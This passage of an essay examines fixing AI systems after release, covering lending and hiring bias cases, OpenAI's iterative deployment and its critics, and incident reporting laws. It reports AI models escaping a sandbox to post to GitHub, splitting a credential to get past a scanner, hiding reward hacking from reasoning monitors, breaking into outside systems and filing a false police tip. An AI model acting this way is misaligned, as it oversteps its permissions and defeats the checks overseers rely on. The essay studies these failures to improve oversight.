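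The bureau also worries that disparate impact claims will lead lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, to avoid being sued, and to hold back from cheaper or newer methods. Many opponents replied that disparate impact matters more as AI makes lending decisions more complex.

One industry commenter argued that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers, but this holds only if lenders know who those borrowers are. A lender that wrongly refuses a whole group, like group B in the earlier example, doesn't know which of its members are creditworthy.

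The new rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would probably be refused or get worse terms under a lender's usual standards. Lenders set these programmes up to widen access to credit, and the programmes also produce repayment records for people whose outcomes would otherwise be missing. Restricting them therefore limits one lawful form of exploration.

As of early December 2026, the rule remains in force while two lawsuits challenge it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community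 developers filed the second suit in that state on 29 October.

Some protections remain whatever happens to the new federal rule. Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court allowed them in 2015. States can use their own laws. Massachusetts argued that Earnest was liable under the state's consumer law because it had broken ECOA, and also that its practices were unfair in themselves. The federal rule weakens the first argument but doesn't affect the second. Lenders also still have to give reasons for refusing credit.

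### Mobley v. Workday

In employment, the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims since 1971, and workers can sue even if federal agencies stop pursuing such claims. The most prominent case about hiring software concerns Workday, whose products more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley says that, starting in 2018, he applied for 80 to 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's products. He complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal employment regulator, in June 2021. It dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued on 21 February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025).

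Mobley alleges that Workday's recommendations disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, so he argues that it is liable as the employers' agent. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that in July 2024 the court refused Workday's second request to dismiss the case.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, so other applicants aged 40 or over could be notified and join. More than 15,000 have joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test at that stage as a low bar. Mobley only had to sufficiently allege that the applicants had all faced one policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them.

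Gathering the evidence then took longer than planned. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the plaintiffs asked for six more months in January 2026, a week before a deadline. They said Workday had handed over data late or incompletely. In June the judge kept claims under California law in the case. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

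The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The rulings so far have decided only which claims can continue and, provisionally, which applicants can sue together. None has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

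### Who made the decision, and who was scored

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" in a filing that Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent.

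Software can strongly influence hiring even when a recruiter makes the final decision, since people can follow biased recommendations closely, as they did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. When Judge Lin certified the age collective, she found that Workday's rankings could amount to a hiring recommendation. But the plaintiffs would still have to prove, among other things, how closely real recruiters follow those rankings.

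Workday also disputes that there is a single system to judge. The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advert, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on.

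That makes it hard for an applicant to show that the software scored him at all. Workday says there is no evidence that it scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined. The plaintiffs' statements cover applications to 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. Someone who applied to ten of these employers at random would have about an 87 per cent chance of picking at least one with a feature switched on. He could not tell which one it was, or whether the feature had anything to do with his rejection.

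Workday notes that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from employers that use its software and employers that don't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most job applications fail anyway. Suppose an older applicant would get an interview 5 per cent of the time without the software and 2.5 per cent of the time with it. In 100 applications to each kind of employer, he would expect 95 failures without it and 97 or 98 with it. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require about 900 applications to each kind of employer.

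No individual can submit that many applications, so plaintiffs need to combine their records. Workday replies that records can't be combined when people applied for thousands of different jobs through differently configured features. Both positions have some merit. Pooling jobs can hide a disparity, as it did in the pymetrics study, but analyzing each job separately would usually leave too few applicants to detect one.

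The evidence is also split among the applicant, who knows his age and that he didn't get the job; the employer, which knows which features it had switched on and what its recruiters did next; and Workday, which has the software. Workday says the data it gave the plaintiffs does not include ages, so their expert did not analyse age. It says the expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. If this is accurate, the lawsuit has not yet produced the comparison at the centre of its age claim.

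If the vendor blames the employer and the employer blames the software, an applicant could be left with nobody to sue. Connecticut law has partly closed this gap since 1 October 2026 by barring employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to supply the evidence before anyone sues. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools each year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and race, using the same kind of ratio as the pymetrics study. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

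The law doesn't set a ratio that tools must meet, and an employer can keep using a tool that gets a poor result. It also doesn't require auditors to test for disparities by age, so even perfect compliance would not have answered the main question in Mobley's collective action. An auditor can combine records from several employers that use the same tool, which could hide a disparity at one of them.

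Few employers seem to publish the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for them from 391 employers. The students found audit results from 18 employers, just under 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may still have complied with the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions can conclude that it has nothing to publish, and outsiders can't check whether it is right.

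Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, the level below which they usually raise concern. That could mean most tools treat groups fairly, or that employers with worse results decided the law didn't apply to them.

Employers that break the law risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but only if the city detects the violation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department also relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor way to detect missing notices because candidates who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to complain.

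### Ten years to ban one variable

The cases differ in how long the system had been in use before an authority required a change, and in whether that change altered the model itself.

| System | First use | Change required by an authority | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card credit decisions | 2019 | None to the scoring | None; the regulator found nothing unlawful |
| Earnest's use of colleges' default rates | 2015 | July 2025, after about ten years | Permanent ban on a variable that Earnest had dropped in 2017 |
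| Workday's screening features | 2018 or earlier, on Mobley's account | None after about eight years | None so far |
| Hiring tools under New York City's law | Varies | Audit and publication only | None required |

These are well-known cases, not a sample of all complaints, and the Apple Card and Workday entries can't count as failures to correct an error because nobody has established that there was one. In the one case where legal action restricted a model, Earnest had already dropped the variable at issue. It did so within about two years, while the ban on bringing the variable back took ten. The settlement's requirement for annual tests may matter more than the ban because it also covers faults that nobody has found yet.

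Counting required changes also misses deterrence. A lender that reads about Earnest may remove a similar variable without telling anyone, and *Mobley* may already have led some employers to switch features off. No one has measured how often this happens. The federal retreat from disparate impact probably makes such changes less common in lending, because a lender that finds a disparity in its own model now risks less by ignoring it.

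If the Workday plaintiffs win, the remedy will determine what happens to the software. Compensation alone would pay applicants whom employers rejected up to six years before the latest filings, but leave the software's features unchanged. A court order or settlement could also require tests or changes, as the Earnest settlement did. By then Workday may have retrained or replaced the disputed features, and someone would have to test the new ones to find out whether they had inherited any faults.

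## What the record implies for fixing AI models after release

Massachusetts barred Earnest from using colleges' default rates about ten years after the company began using them. A company that releases a chatbot or a coding agent can't wait that long for a regulator, so if it plans to fix faults after release, it has to find most of them itself. OpenAI has defended such a plan, which it calls iterative deployment. It involves releasing steadily more capable models and using what the company learns from each one to make the next one safer.

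### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks. On that view, developers can learn little about AGI from today's models, and can only practise by treating them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which it at first withheld. It now expects continuous progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Releasing models also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

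OpenAI considers lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the company may offer it only to trusted users or in a restricted setting, or release tools the model has made while withholding the model itself.

OpenAI doesn't set its argument out as premises, but anyone who relies on fixing faults after release needs four things to be true.

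| Premise | A case where it held | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Use reveals faults that tests miss | Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery within days | Borrowers whom a lender wrongly refuses leave no repayment records |
| Evidence of the fault reaches people who can fix it | Waymo's engineers saw a rise in school-bus violations | 210 successful appeals left the Colombian cartoon in Meta's matching bank |
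| The fix arrives before serious or irreversible harm | Waymo updated its school-bus software before that fault caused a collision | Zillow had agreed to buy thousands more homes by the time it stopped |
| The developer has a reason to act | Zillow lost money on homes it overpaid for | Facebook gave angry reactions extra weight for about three years |

Developers will correct a fault in time only if all four premises hold for it. If each premise held for 80 per cent of faults, independently of the others, developers would correct 41 per cent in time. In practice the premises tend to fail together, because a fault that nobody notices also does the developer no harm.

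The last premise also depends on how much evidence the developer demands before it holds a model back. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's statement biases it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI made a decision of this sort the following month, when it launched a GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

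### The model that got round its restrictions

OpenAI's newest evidence for its policy comes from a model it had released only to some of its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work on hard problems for very long periods without help. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

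In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet, then submitted its result to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

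OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that can pause a session. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence isn't. When OpenAI replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

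This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for the other premises, because the conditions were unusually favourable. The users worked for OpenAI, which could change the model and was monitoring what it did. The replay also tested the new safeguards on the same failures that had prompted them, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those failures the safeguards caught.

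OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub submission, but it couldn't fully undo the leak because other contestants had already seen it. At least six later record-breaking entries cited the submission, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The leak did no harm because it contained only a better way to train a small model, but instructions for a weapon would have been just as hard to take back.

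### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth (2022) accepts in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that trial and error works in most technical fields. If it also works for AI, he argues, people will probably notice the problems and fix them, and humanity will probably survive. He concludes that most of the danger lies in situations where trial and error fails, and that safety researchers should concentrate on those.

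Two such situations were already well known. AI might improve so suddenly that its makers have to get the first dangerous system right on the first try, or a model might behave well during testing to deceive them. Wentworth spends most of the essay on more ordinary breakdowns.

In the simplest case, a correction hides the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who is worried about error messages on her dashboard and pays programmers to reduce them. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors. It still fails just as often, but silently, so nobody fixes it. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, works the same way. Suppose 100 of a model's answers are wrong, and raters notice 80 of the mistakes. Training might remove all 80. The developer would then see no mistakes, although 20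 remain, all of a type that raters overlook. Training may even add more mistakes of that type if those answers please the raters. Selecting for high ratings is enough to cause this, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. It works perfectly, and he publishes the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Using the generator would not have prompted him to ask. Asking an AI which questions to ask helps only if people can check its answers. If one adviser told a medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder that a certain powder would explode, and another said it would let him see distant places, he could not tell which to believe.

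Some harms also emerge too slowly to be corrected by trial and error. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did its damage over decades of use by millions of people. No laboratory test of an engine would have shown that damage. The history only partly supports his point, because workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in the 1920s, and doctors warned at the time about putting lead in exhaust fumes. Some of the delay occurred because companies and governments did not act on the warnings.

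### Christiano's objection

Wentworth's last argument comes from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). You can find out how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work, but you can't use trial and error to help him work out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether you succeeded. Machine learning makes people much better at tasks with quickly measurable results, so society will increasingly pursue what it can measure. For instance, a police force that aims to reduce recorded crime might suppress complaints and hide its own failures.

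Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and respond with better measures and special rules. But as the systems grow more complex, people will need automated help to find the problems, and that help will also pursue measurable goals. There might never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

The second half of Christiano's essay is about models that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a model that sought influence would score well because doing its job well is a good way to be given more to do. If developers favour the models that seem best behaved, they give such a model another reason to seem well behaved. Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce models like this, but he thinks it very plausible that it would happen by default. They would cause little trouble until so much depended on automated systems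 that people could not recover if many failed at once. He adds that if developers are good at fixing small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one that alarms people into a larger response.

The cases from lending, hiring and social media support the first half of this much better than the second. The health-care algorithm and Facebook's ranking both did well on the measures their makers chose but missed what mattered. None of these models had goals of its own, so their history is not evidence for or against influence-seeking.

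### How far the replies go

Wentworth divides the possibilities into worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. There may be many in between, where developers succeed only if they catch enough faults early enough. In those worlds, each extra round of correction makes success more likely. Training on people's ratings removes some faults and hides others, and developers have to measure which effect is larger in each case.

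Defenders can also point to successful corrections. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days and paused its long-running model before outsiders could use it. But a company rolls back a model only after someone has noticed a fault, so a list of rollbacks leaves out the unnoticed faults that Wentworth and Christiano worry about. The rollbacks show that companies can fix conspicuous faults quickly, but we can't tell from them what share of all faults is conspicuous.

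Gradual release is a better answer, because it limits the harm from faults nobody has found yet and gives developers more attempts before the stakes rise. But developers could learn a great deal from the mistakes of weaker models and still have only one chance with a model whose first serious mistake is irreversible. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth's essay, asks whether developers could begin with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully work towards one that always does. Its author still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

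### Google's accidental penalty

Tests can partly settle whether a correction removes a fault or only hides it, and Google measured this in October 2026. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. They look especially for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score through a shortcut, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

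*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related words became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

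Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 of which appeared in the reasoning. If shortcuts increased by the same 26 per cent as the features associated with them, there would have been 126 at the end. Of these, 80 would have appeared in the reasoning and 46 would not, about four times the original 11. The problem would have seemed somewhat smaller to someone who read only the reasoning, and much smaller to someone who counted suspicious words.

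In a comparable run where the penalty did not have access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made them disappear in the other run. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model, but they do show that the situation in Wentworth's software executive example can occur in a real model without any plan to deceive. The penalty damaged the first of the five steps of correction by removing the trace.

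Google discovered this because it also had the solutions themselves to examine, which the penalty on the reasoning had not affected in the same way. The company cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An error can leave a good trace and still go unnoticed for months. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved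 murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about it until then.

Anthropic was running a test, but the form and the murder were real. It made no difference to the police whether the company had formally released the model for this purpose.

From the first day, the police site had the tip, which was marked as spam and never forwarded to officers, and Anthropic had the log of what its model did. The spam label kept the tip from wasting detectives' time or reaching a grieving family, but it also removed the most likely source of a complaint. The effect was similar in Allegheny County, where child-welfare screeners overrode wrong scores and the faulty model stayed in use. A safeguard that catches an error protects people from it, but the system's maker doesn't learn from the error unless someone also reports it.

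The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic describes the real-world effects as minimal.

Anthropic's search for more serious incidents shows how hard it can be to find the relevant records among so many. In July 2026 the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates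 AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Records of the January break-in had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months when preparations for an outside review brought it to light. The final search is reassuring, though it relied on one Claude model to judge the conduct of others. If the models share blind spots, the search could have missed what earlier checks missed, much as an AI appeals reviewer might repeat the mistakes of the tool that banned an account.

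Companies can also know about a fault without changing what they release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that the company had described both tendencies in reports on earlier models. OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o. It had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but had not made their work part of its checks before launch.

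After the October findings, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, cutting off access protects outsiders but means the company will learn less from its tests.

### What developers have to report

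Anthropic published these findings itself. Several laws and agreements now require or promise some reporting or outside checks, and each helps with different steps in correcting errors.

| Measure | What companies must do or have promised | Steps it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitor systems in use, report serious incidents and investigate them | Finding a trace, getting it to someone who can act, identifying the cause |
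| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies | Getting the trace to someone who can act, identifying the cause |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Getting the trace to someone who can act, giving the company a reason to fix the fault |
| White House accord | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Identifying the cause and, if auditors return, checking that the fix has held |

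The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover software for hiring and credit scoring, where errors are hardest to see. Providers will have to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use, and normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as these. Even then, providers may not recognise an incident when their systems wrongly reject good applicants.

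The postponement doesn't affect the duties of companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also lets members of the public report incidents and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, so evidence doesn't have to pass through the company's management.

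Neither law would have done much about the Philadelphia tip. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. SB 53's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder meets neither definition, although a developer can learn as much from a near miss like this as from an accident, with far less harm. The deadlines also start only when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic took seven months to find the January break-in, so a 15-day deadline would not have started until August.

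The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. The value of the audits will depend on whether the auditors can see a company's records, as the pymetrics researchers could, and whether they check again after a repair, as the Gender Shades researchers did.

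### Conditions for relying on later fixes

A developer can make the four premises more likely to hold, most obviously by releasing a model in stages. The stages have to be large enough and last long enough to reveal a fault. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and a fault that will seriously harm one in 100,000 of them. Releasing it to everyone would harm about 1,000 people, while releasing it to a million would harm about ten, enough for an attentive company to notice. With a first stage of 10,000 users, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that the fault harms anyone, so a trial in which nobody was harmed would be very weak evidence that the fault was absent. If the harm takes months to appear, as it did when Facebook removed its quality measures, the company needs to keep some users on the old version for that long for comparison.

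Random checks can find faults that nobody complains about. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no instance of a fault, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one conversation in 1,000. This helps with common faults like flattery but is nearly useless for very rare ones. Reviewers also need evidence that wasn't itself shaped by training. Google's run suggests checking what a model did as well as how it explained itself, and a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings should judge the result by a different measure. In lending and hiring, random checks require accepting some people the model would reject.

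People need a way to complain about a model that doesn't depend on the developer's interest in hearing from them. The police department was not Anthropic's customer, and a rejected job applicant is not Workday's. An outside body could collect reports about each model, but counting them isn't enough, as the Colombian cartoon shows. The body also has to be able to require an answer from the people who maintain the model.

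A company should also keep earlier versions of a model so that it can roll back, and periodically test that they still work. But a rollback affects only what the company still controls. It can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and it may not undo effects on users. Turning off X's algorithm, for example, did not shift users' political views back. If the faulty model's outputs are already in its successor's training data, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, the company has to clean that data too.

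If a fault could cause irreversible harm, such as a leaked weapon design or an attack on a hospital's computers, the developer has to find it before release. Tests will miss some faults, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model, so a good test result alone does not justify giving a model the means to do such harm. The developer can withhold those means, for instance by keeping the model off the live internet or limiting it to a few closely watched users, and grant them only as evidence accumulates. This is slower and gives up some of the benefits that OpenAI rightly counts in favour of release. A lender that approves 25 doubtful loans makes a similar sacrifice, but it knows in advance the most it can lose.
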